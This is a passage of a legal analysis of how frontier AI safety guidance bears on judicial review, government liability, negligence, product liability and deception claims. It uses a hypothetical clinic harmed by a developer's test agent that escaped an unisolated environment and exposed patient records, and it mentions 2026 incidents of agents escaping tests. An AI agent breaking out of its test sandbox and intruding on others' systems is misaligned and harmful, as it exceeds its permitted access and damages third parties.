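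Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2015) applied the principle to an internal instruction. A student who wanted to extend his visa had to show that his bank balance had stayed high enough for 28 days, but his bank statement covered only 22. Officials rejected the application without asking for the missing pages, although the instruction was to ask in such cases. The Supreme Court set the refusal aside, even though the student had not known about the instruction when he applied.

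Legitimate expectation is a related doctrine based on a promise or a settled practice. The promise must be clear, unambiguous and unqualified. In R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan (1999), a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and other severely disabled patients a home for life in a particular building, but later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because breaking it would have been so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Judges are more willing to enforce a promise made to a few people than a general policy, which governments need to be able to change.

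If a British public body had a published policy of inspecting test environments before approving a test, but approved the developer's test without an inspection, the clinic would have a good claim under Lumba. The clinic would not need to show that it had relied on the policy. The body could defend itself by giving a good reason for departing from the policy, such as an emergency. If the clinic won, the court would normally grant a declaration or order a fresh decision, and neither would cover the clinic's bill.

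"Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" offers no such opening, because it contains no policy for officials to follow and promises the clinic nothing.

### Asking an agency to enforce

An agency cannot enforce advice as if it were law. At most, the association could ask the agency to enforce a binding rule that covers the same conduct, or to write one.

American courts usually won't review an agency's refusal to bring a case. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. An agency has to weigh its budget, priorities and chance of winning, and it knows more about these than a judge does. Courts can review a refusal if a statute tells the agency when it must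 act. The Court left open whether they can also do so if an agency wrongly believes it has no power to act, or adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory responsibilities.

Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004) largely prevents the association from getting around Chaney by complaining about a general failure to supervise AI testing. Environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that the agency had a statutory duty to preserve. The Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action the law requires. Preserving the land was mandatory, but the statute let the agency choose how. The groups also pointed to a land-use plan in which the agency had said it would monitor the vehicles. The Court treated this as a statement of priorities, so the agency could put off the monitoring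 if money ran short.

If an agency's AI safety plan said it "will" check developers' test environments every year, a court following Norton would probably not order the checks. But a court could enforce a statute that required an inspection report on each frontier developer by 1 March, because it could order the agency to produce the report without taking over the agency's work.

British courts also give regulators considerable discretion. In R (Delo) v Information Commissioner (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the UK's data protection regulator must handle complaints but need not reach a final view on each one. Patients whose records the agent exposed could insist on a response but not a full investigation.

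### Petitioning for a rule

The association is in a stronger procedural position if it asks an American agency for a new binding rule. Under section 553(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act, any interested person may petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The agency must respond within a reasonable time and briefly explain any refusal, and a court can usually review that explanation. Chaney doesn't prevent this review, because agencies refuse petitions less often than they decline to prosecute, and their reasons for refusing petitions are more likely to involve questions of law.

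Massachusetts v. EPA (2007) began with such a petition in October 1999, when a group of organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, partly because it thought regulation would conflict with the President's other climate policies. The Supreme Court said that review of such refusals is "extremely limited", but found this one unlawful because the agency's reasons were unrelated to the statutory test, which was whether the gases endanger health or welfare. The ruling came seven and a half years after the petition and required the agency only to reconsider.

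For AI testing, the difficult part is finding an agency with the power to make the rule.

- NIST has no general power to regulate developers.

- The Commerce Department's export bureau can issue binding rules, but section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* excludes export-control functions from section 553. The right to petition disappears with it, as does the duty to explain a refusal.

- The Department of Health and Human Services regulates the security of medical records, but its powers cover health providers, insurers and their contractors. A developer with no connection to the clinic is none of these. A petition to this department might end with stricter rules for the clinic.

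- The Federal Trade Commission can make rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, and poor isolation of AI tests might qualify as unfair. It has to show that the practice is prevalent and go through a slow procedure with public hearings.

The trade commission looks like the best choice. The association's petition should include draft wording and evidence that several developers have had the same problem, such as the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the commission fails to reply, the association can sue over unreasonable delay, but courts allow agencies with competing priorities years to respond. If the commission refuses because it prefers to use its staff on fraud, a court would probably accept that. Even a successful petition would come too late for the clinic, because a new rule would normally apply only to future conduct.

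### Failure to act in the European Union

Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a person can sue an EU institution that has unlawfully failed to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If it does not take a position within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue.

The article excludes failures to issue a recommendation or an opinion, so the association could not use it to obtain better guidance. The missing measure must also be one that the institution should have addressed to the claimant or that would have concerned the claimant directly and individually. A decision ordering a developer to isolate its tests would be addressed to the developer, so the association would have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually. Even then, the Commission can usually end the case by replying that it will not act, because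 a refusal counts as taking a position.

The Commission also has wide discretion over enforcement. In Star Fruit v Commission (1989), a banana importer wanted the Commission to take France to court over its import rules, but the Court of Justice held that private parties cannot force the Commission to do this. The Commission's powers under the AI Act are separate, but the Act also mostly provides that it "may" investigate and fine the providers of general-purpose models. The association could write to the Commission about the clinic's breach and might well persuade it to investigate, but would have little chance of forcing it to.

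### Customers who lost access in June 2026

Users sometimes object that the government enforced too much. Legion had a good case for standing to challenge the order that cut off Fable 5, and its complaint asserted a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But it had difficulty finding a cause of action.

CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported that the firm asked the court to "vacate and set aside" the directive. This is the standard remedy under the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, but section 4821 also exempts export controls from those provisions. A customer therefore cannot argue that Commerce ignored evidence, gave no reasons or changed its policy without explanation. The section does not mention FOIA, though, so a customer could still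 request the department's records.

In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) explained for the D.C. Circuit how little review is left. The department had barred a spinning mill in Xinjiang from receiving American exports because of alleged forced labour. The company argued that the relevant section of the export statute covered threats such as weapons and terrorism, and did not mention human rights. The court replied that the company had to show a violation of a "clear and mandatory" statutory limit, not just an ordinary mistake in reading the statute. It quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a losing American football team's long throw in the last seconds. The Supreme Court repeated the phrase in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

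Two parts of Katsas's opinion would have hurt Legion. The statute lets the department take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and the court read this power broadly. The court also doubted that a claimant could use this kind of review to challenge an agency for breaking its own regulations. Some of the best arguments against the June directive, such as the one about the meaning of "release", are of that type, so the Accardi principle may be unavailable for them.

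Legion did cite one specific statutory prohibition, the Berman Amendment, which protects the free flow of "informational materials" such as books and films. But Harvard Law Review's essay notes that the amendment limits the President's emergency economic powers and has no equivalent in the export regulations. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department had at least a plausible legal framework but doubted that remote use of a model is an export. That doubt might have been enough for Legion to win under ordinary review, but under the Changji standard the government can probably win with a plausible reading.

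Section 4821 does not bar constitutional claims, but a customer has a weaker one than the developer. In O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's right to public funding, which would have forced its residents to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. The government could make the same argument about Anthropic's customers. Legion's lawyer objected, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, that a federal agency should not be able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case ended before a judge could address that objection.

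Which legal power the government used made a large difference. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a federal judge held that other measures against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, were "illegal and baseless". Those measures did not depend on the export statute.

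The clinic has not lost access, but the exclusion could still affect it. If Congress ever used export law to make developers isolate their tests, neither the clinic nor the association could obtain ordinary review of weak rules.

### Compensation from the government

Even if officials behaved badly, the clinic will struggle to recover its $600,000 from the government. People can sue the United States for damages only where Congress has consented. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress accepted liability for federal employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under state law. Before suing, the clinic would have to send the agency a written claim for a specific sum within two years and allow it six months to respond.

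The Act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function". Berkovitz v. United States (1988) set out a two-step test for this exception. A court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what to do, the official had no choice and the exception does not apply. Otherwise, the court asks whether the choice was of a kind that involves public policy, such as balancing safety against cost.

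Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine as a baby. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the regulations required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because officials had no discretion to skip that step.

United States v. Gaubert (1991) shows how much the exception still protects. Federal regulators had become closely involved in running a failing Texas savings institution, and its largest shareholder sued for $100 million. The Supreme Court held that everyday management decisions can be discretionary too. If a statute, regulation or agency guideline leaves officials a choice, courts presume that they based that choice on policy. The Court contrasted this with an official who causes a crash while driving on government business, because the choices involved in driving have nothing to do with policy.

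So cautious wording in guidance protects the government. Suppose a federal agency had supervised the developer's test under guidance that staff "should consider" checking the network connection. The exception would almost certainly cover staff who decided not to check. If their instructions required them to disconnect the machines before every test, and they forgot, the clinic could get past the first step of Berkovitz. It would still need to show that a private supervisor would have owed it a duty under state law. In the actual clinic example, no federal employee was involved, so the clinic has no realistic claim against the United States.

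Legion would have had similar trouble getting compensation. Restricting a model on national security grounds is plainly a policy choice. A claim that the government had taken Legion's property would have to overcome Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923). In that case, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, including steel that Omnia had a contract to buy cheaply. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing.

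British law has no general exception of this kind, and public bodies can be liable for negligence much as private people are. But like private people, they rarely have a duty to protect strangers from someone else. In Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police (2015), a woman made an emergency call about a violent former partner, the police mishandled it, and he killed her. The Supreme Court held by a majority that the police owed her no duty in negligence. A clinic that sued a British regulator for failing to stop an unsafe AI test would face the same objection, unless the regulator had specifically taken responsibility for protecting the clinic.

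Since Francovich v Italy (1991), member states have had to compensate people for some breaches of EU law. The rule broken must be meant to give individuals rights, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the loss. Similar conditions apply to the EU's own institutions. A claim based on an ignored recommendation would fail the first condition.

Peter Paul v Germany (2004) is a discouraging precedent for claims over a failure to enforce the AI Act itself. Savers who had lost money in a failed bank sued Germany for poor supervision, relying on EU banking directives. The Court of Justice accepted that the directives aimed to protect depositors, but held that this did not give depositors a right to competent supervision. The AI Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights may therefore not be enough, and a European clinic would have to find something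 in the Act that entitles victims to have the Commission enforce it.

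## Using guidance as evidence in negligence and product liability claims

The clinic has a much better chance of recovering its $600,000 from the developer than from the government. The obvious claim is negligence, for which the clinic must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. The advice to isolate test environments is most useful for proving breach. It hardly helps with the biggest weakness in the clinic's case, which is that its loss may be purely financial.

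American negligence law varies by state. California's version matters most here, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

### Duty and foreseeable harm

The clinic does not need a contract with the developer to sue for negligence. California's Civil Code makes people generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, has a similar rule for anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. The paper adds that nobody can sue the agent itself, because it is not a legal person. The clinic therefore has to base its claim on how the developer's staff set up and supervised the test.

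Guidance does not create this duty, because officials cannot make developers liable to strangers just by publishing advice. But it can help judges decide whether a duty exists, because they ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Although a developer can rarely predict each step an agent will take, some scholars argue that a court need only ask whether failures of that general type were foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this approach helps establish a duty, though it does not show how to divide blame among several people. If officials had warned that agents could escape badly isolated tests, the developer could hardly call the breach unforeseeable, even if nobody could have guessed that the agent would choose a clinic.

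The date of the guidance can affect when liability begins. In Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (1984), an English judge held shipyard owners liable for their workers' deafness only from 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published a pamphlet called *Noise and the Worker*. From then on, a reasonable employer would have known about the danger and how to reduce it. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 now set a similar date for AI agents, whatever any guidance recommended.

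### Why ignoring guidance is not negligence in itself

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute can amount to negligence without further proof of carelessness. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute, ordinance or regulation and the violation caused injury to a person or property. The injury must also be of the kind the law aimed to prevent, and the victim must belong to the group it aimed to protect. The defendant must then prove that it behaved reasonably.

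Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) applies the doctrine to an AI company. Lines alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and encouraged him before he attempted suicide in March 2025. His lawyers address all four elements for each of two laws, California's ban on practising medicine without a licence and a newer law against AI systems that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. The newer law looks like the weaker basis because it took effect in January 2026, after the attempt.

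The clinic fails at the first element because agency guidance is not a statute, ordinance or regulation. The distinction makes sense because a legislature that imposes a safety rule has already decided what careful people must do, whereas officials who write guidance usually expect some companies to find other ways of being careful. If courts presumed negligence whenever a company departed from guidance, the guidance would become nearly binding without any vote.

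California's 2025 frontier AI statute binds developers, but it mainly concerns disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The clinic's loss is probably not the kind of harm it was written to prevent.

### Guidance as evidence of the standard of care

Guidance can still help a jury decide what a careful developer would have done. Fryc cites two decisions for this point in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

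In Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five (2000), a nine-year-old girl slipped on the monkey bars at her South Carolina school and broke her leg. The trial judge kept the jury from hearing about playground guidelines from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the jury found for the school district. The state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. The guidelines did not bind the district, but the court thought that evidence of such standards was often "highly probative" of the standard of care. In Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises (2012), a personal-injury claim against a cruise line, the federal judge wrote that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

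Muncie Aviation v. Party Doll Fleet (1975) is closer to AI testing because it involved official advice to a technical industry. After an aircraft collision, a federal appeals court approved the use as evidence of Federal Aviation Administration circulars on how pilots should approach an airport, even though pilots had no legal duty to follow them.

The clinic would normally need an expert witness to explain how careful developers use the guidance and why it applied to this test. The developer could ask the judge to remind the jury that the guidance is not law.

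Vague guidance is much less useful as evidence. *NIST framework might help organizations prepare for AI regulations* (Appel, 2023) quotes a NIST scientist calling the agency's AI Risk Management Framework "not a checklist". The framework leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept, so an expert would struggle to testify that a developer had breached it. Advice to isolate test environments is more definite, but it could mean disconnecting the machines entirely or only blocking certain outgoing connections. The developer would say that it did isolate its tests but made one mistake in the settings.

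The clinic's best reply is that a careful developer checks that the isolation works before starting a test. Guidance recommending that check would help the clinic more than a general statement about isolation. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat an AI system's safety features as evidence of how careful its makers were, and specific guidance would give a court something to compare those features with.

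### When the developer followed the guidance

A developer can use the same evidence in its defence. Having followed official recommendations helps its case, but a court can still find that it was careless.

In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

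British judges gave more weight to official advice in Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011). Knitwear workers blamed their hearing loss on factory noise of 85 to 90 decibels, but a 1972 government code had recommended a limit of 90. The Supreme Court held by three votes to two that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s.

Compliance with guidance is likely to protect an AI developer less than compliance with the noise code protected employers. The noise code specified a numerical level, and knowledge about noise changed slowly. The British guidance on frontier AI dates from October 2023, long before agents were breaking into companies' networks during tests. A developer that in 2026 did only what this guidance recommended would look out of date.

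Compliance may also fail to protect a company that knew about a danger. Fryc lists several decisions allowing punitive damages against companies that had followed their industry's standards. In Flax v. DaimlerChrysler (2008), the company knew a risk remained but neither fixed it nor warned people. Some states have gone further than the courts by creating statutory defences for companies that follow a named standard.

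### Weighing the cost of isolation against the risk

Hand later suggested a test for whether someone should have taken a precaution. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Under his test, failing to take the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

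Suppose that, without isolation, the developer faces a 2% chance each year of a serious breach that would cause $5 million in losses. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. If isolation would remove the whole risk for $50,000 a year, skipping it is negligent, because the developer saves $50,000 but imposes an expected cost of $100,000 on other people.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The developer's expert would probably argue for one of the last three rows in this table.

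| Assumption | Expected loss avoided each year | Is it negligent to save the $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation removes the whole 2% risk of a $5 million loss | $100,000 | Yes |
| Isolation only reduces the risk from 2% to 1.2% | $40,000 | No |
| The risk was 0.5% to begin with | $25,000 | No |
| The loss is only the clinic's $600,000 | $12,000 | No |

With a $5 million loss, isolation is worth its cost only if it reduces the yearly risk by more than one percentage point. The clinic should dispute the last row's assumption that the loss is $5 million, because the test considers the loss the developer could have foreseen to everyone its agents might harm, which may be larger than this one victim's bill.

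Guidance can affect each part of the calculation. An official warning about escaped agents suggests that *P* was high enough to worry about, and a description of what those agents could damage helps to estimate *L*. If an agency consulted developers before it recommended isolation, and most of them then adopted it, a developer that did not will have trouble arguing that *B* was too high.

But guidance seldom contains probabilities, so the clinic's expert would have to get them from incident records. At the rate of Anthropic's first three incidents, about one per 47,000 test runs, a developer would have a 2% chance of at least one incident a year if it did 950 runs, and a 95% chance if it did 141,000. These figures assume that the runs were independent, but they were not, because many shared the same misconfiguration. Most incidents would also cost far less than $5 million.

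Under the standard instruction, Californian juries consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. They do not apply the formula, but it is still useful for choosing which omission to complain about. An automated check that a test machine cannot reach the internet probably costs much less than $50,000 a year, so the clinic has a stronger argument about the missing check than about isolation in general.

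### Proving that the precaution would have worked

The clinic must also show that the recommended measure would probably have prevented the breach. This is easy if the guidance called for disconnecting the test machines, because an agent with no connection could not have reached the booking system. It is harder if the guidance recommended only software barriers, because the developer could cite the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models and argue that a capable agent might have got out anyway.

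Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which Lines's lawyers also cite, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still dispute whether its own conduct caused the breach.

This part of the case will usually depend on the records of the test. Yao argues that courts should treat the log of an agent's actions as the main evidence of where things went wrong. A court can order a developer to hand over such records quickly. In Jane Doe's lawsuit over a stalker who used ChatGPT, a judge gave OpenAI until 17 April 2026, eight days after Doe sued, to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. However, that was an emergency, and most claimants wait much longer.

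The developer may also use guidance against the clinic. The US health department publishes voluntary cybersecurity goals for health providers. If the clinic ignored them, a jury could find it partly to blame. In California a finding that the clinic was 30% at fault would reduce its damages from $600,000 to $420,000.

### The rule against purely financial loss

Courts in the United States and Britain usually refuse to award damages in negligence for financial loss unless it results from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English steelworks. The steelworks recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 profit it lost on four further batches because it had no power to melt them.

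California applies a similar rule. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected local businesses' claims for income they lost when a leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of households from their homes. The losses were easy to foresee, but the court saw no sensible way to limit liability if purely financial losses counted. The rule has an exception where the two sides have a special relationship, for instance because the defendant was doing work intended to benefit the claimant. A developer testing its own agent has no such relationship with a clinic it has never heard of.

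How much the clinic can recover may therefore depend on which losses make up the $600,000. If the agent damaged equipment, the clinic should be able to recover the repair costs and the resulting lost income. Recovery for deleted or corrupted files is less certain, because courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose. If the agent only exposed the records, most of the loss will come from investigators' fees, letters to patients and cancelled appointments, and the developer will argue that these losses are purely financial.

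The clinic could rely on Dittman v. UPMC (2018), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue a hospital group over stolen personal data even though their losses were financial. But the hospital group had required the employees to provide that data, whereas the developer had collected nothing from the clinic.

Guidance cannot solve this problem because it proves only that the loss was foreseeable, which the gas leak decision shows is not enough. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in, but it requires intentional access and rules out claims for negligent software design. No court appears to have treated an agent's goals as its developer's intention.

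### Product liability and the Garcia case

In American product liability law, a claimant can often win by showing that a defective product caused the injury, without proving carelessness. This claim would probably fail in the clinic example because the developer was still testing the agent and had not supplied it to anyone. If the developer had sold the agent and a customer's copy had broken into the clinic, the clinic might have a claim in California, which allows bystanders to sue over defective products. The limits on recovering financial loss would apply here too.

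Lines's lawyers use both California tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Guidance is more useful for the second test, because a recommended safeguard suggests that a safer design was feasible. A company must also warn people about dangers that were known or knowable when it sold the product, and a government warning is good evidence that a danger was knowable. States differ on whether juries may hear this kind of evidence. The California Supreme Court held in Kim v. Toyota (2018) that industry practice is sometimes admissible in a design case, but Pennsylvania's courts exclude industry standards from strict liability claims.

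Developers also argue that software is not a product. Product liability law developed around physical objects, but courts increasingly look at what a particular feature does. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that a federal judge took this approach in March 2025 to claims that social media apps had harmed young people. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that a company may win such a case and still have to disclose much about its design decisions and internal testing.

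Garcia v. Character Technologies was an early test of liability for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following conversations on Character.AI. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge let her product claims continue so far as they concerned the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The ruling did not depend on government guidance. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so a higher court is unlikely to review the ruling. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed her suit as active on its case tracker in February.

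### The ChatGPT cases

The largest group of American chatbot injury cases is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI and paused them until a single judge could take over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including the father of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The allegations include that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

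Lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expected them to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, and Iowa's complaint includes a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, the closest match to the clinic example. A separate federal case is continuing because the judge refused in April to halt it in favour of the state proceedings (Daily Journal, 2026).

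OpenAI disputes all of these allegations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in the Raine case it has blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI could not make that argument against the clinic, which never used the developer's product.

The complaints rely much more on OpenAI's own rules than on the government's. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is closest to the clinic's position, because Doe is suing as a victim of someone else's use of ChatGPT. She alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, that staff restored the account the next day, and that the company did nothing after she reported him. To show that OpenAI should have acted, her lawyers cite its usage policies, which prohibit harassment. Neither her lawyers nor Lines's cite government guidance in setting out their clients' negligence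 claims.

The parents of Bowen Wan take a similar approach. Wan, who had epilepsy, died after allegedly following a ChatGPT plan to stop her medication. Her parents compare two parts of OpenAI's published rules for its models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family argues that this difference shows OpenAI knew how to build the stronger safeguard.

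This choice is sensible, partly because a company's own rules are usually more specific than government guidance and help show what the company knew. Guidance on frontier AI also focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which have little to do with these injuries. A complaint does not have to list all the evidence, so experts may still introduce the NIST framework later. The clinic should cite the advice on isolation and also look for the developer's internal testing rules.

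### Whether courts already use the NIST framework

Fryc writes that courts "are already using frameworks like NIST's AI RMF to define the standard of care", but the article's evidence does not support this. Elledge was about a playground, Cook was about a cruise ship, and the decisions on punitive damages involved vehicles and tyres. Fryc cites Garcia only as an example of a plaintiff who argued that a chatbot was a defective product. Later in the article, Fryc claims only that courts "can" use such frameworks.

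The modest version is probably right. The playground guidelines in Elledge were voluntary and came from a federal agency, like the NIST framework, and there is no obvious reason to treat AI differently. When NIST published the framework, the law firm Akin Gump predicted that it would "likely be used to assess reasonableness". Nearly four years later, there appears to be no reported decision in which a court used the framework, or any other government guidance on frontier AI, to decide how careful a developer should have been. EPIC (2024) accused OpenAI of failing to meet government standards for responsible AI, but in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, not in court.

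The clinic can ask a judge to admit the advice on isolation by analogy with Elledge and Muncie Aviation, but it has no precedent about AI to cite.

### The new EU directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

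Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law, and that the requirement was meant to protect against the type of damage the claimant suffered. Mandatory requirements set a minimum level of safety, so a product that falls below one is very likely less safe than people are entitled to expect. Ignoring guidance does not trigger the presumption, because guidance sets no legal minimum and a company that departs from it may have found an equally safe alternative.

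A claimant could still use guidance indirectly, by citing the Code of Practice to show what the AI Act's duties on systemic risk and cybersecurity involve, proving that the developer breached them, and then asking for the presumption. The developer would argue that these duties are not product safety requirements of the kind the directive means. The Court of Justice has not decided the point.

A court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Guidance describing the same fault could help to show that likelihood. Guidance can also defeat a company's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

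None of this helps the clinic, because only individuals can claim under the directive. A company is also not liable for a product it has not yet put on the market or into service. Even if the agent had been on sale, the patients would have trouble claiming, because a loss of privacy does not count as damage. Medically recognised psychological harm does count, so a European with injuries like those alleged in the ChatGPT cases would have a much better claim.

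A European clinic would have to use national negligence law instead. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. German law, for example, generally excludes purely financial loss from negligence claims unless the defendant broke a law intended to protect people like the claimant. A clinic in Germany could recover its costs if it persuaded a court that the AI Act's cybersecurity duty is such a law, but advice on isolating tests would not count as one.

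## Suing over a developer's promise to follow guidance

The developer in the clinic example voluntarily said on its website that it follows the government's advice on isolating tests. If that statement is false, people it misled may be able to sue for deception, even though they could not have sued over the advice itself. A developer that promises nothing avoids this risk, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer phrases like "may consider".

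### What a private deception claim needs

A private claimant generally has to prove that the company made a false statement of fact, that the statement would matter to a reasonable buyer, and that the claimant relied on it and lost something as a result. Common-law fraud also requires proof that the company knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Many consumer statutes drop that requirement.

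A developer's claim that it follows government guidance is only as definite as the guidance. It therefore falls between a statement of fact, such as "We disconnect our test machines from the internet," and what lawyers call puffery, such as "We take safety seriously," over which no court will award damages. A claim to follow the NIST framework would be hard to disprove, since the framework leaves so many decisions to the company.

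Two lawsuits show roughly which company statements investors can sue over. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, and shareholders argued that publishing the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such codes describe aspirations and do not promise that staff will comply. After a 2010 explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine, a federal judge let shareholders sue over the company's safety claims. Massey had published a specific accident rate, which the shareholders said was false.

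A promise is harder to sue over. A promise to hire an auditor is fraudulent only if the company made it without intending to keep it. If the company changed its mind later, breaking the promise matters in law only if the promise was part of a contract.

The claimant in the clinic example could also have trouble proving that the developer's claim to follow the advice was false. If the developer isolated 100,000 tests properly and misconfigured one, the claim was arguably true as a description of its normal practice. The claim is much harder to defend if the same faulty settings affected thousands of tests, or if nobody ever checked the settings. The claimant has to prove such failures from the developer's records. In National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio (2003), a California court held that private plaintiffs cannot demand that a company substantiate its advertising, although some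 public officials can.

A developer might also argue that it was taking part in a public debate about AI safety, which the First Amendment protects. Nike made a similar argument after an activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of lying about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that a company describing its own operations to potential customers is engaging in commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is false or misleading. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding it, and the parties settled.

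The clinic cannot show that it relied on the developer's statement about isolation, because it never read the developer's website. California recognises a narrow exception where somebody else relied on the falsehood. In Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for a man while allegedly concealing complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a student there said he molested her. She could sue the officials although she had never seen the references, because her school had relied on them. The clinic might argue that a testing partner similarly trusted the developer's promise, but the California Supreme Court limited the exception to foreseeable risks of physical injury, which excludes the clinic's leaked records and $600,000 bill.

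The worried user has a stronger claim if the promise influenced a purchase. A user who paid $240 for a year's subscription, but would have paid only $220 without the statement about isolation, has lost $20. Most ordinary subscribers would struggle to show that they cared how the company configured its test machines, but a hospital buying an AI agent might have asked about that. Terms of service can force customers into individual arbitration, but the California Supreme Court held in McGill v. Citibank (2017) that such terms cannot make consumers give up the right to seek an order protecting the general public.

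Customers recently sued Anthropic over how much use they got from expensive Claude subscriptions. Atkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* that a federal magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading". Those customers bought the advertised product and can try to measure what they received, which would be harder to do with most safety promises.

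### What the White House Accord promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent set of safety promises American developers have made to the public. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page document, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text.

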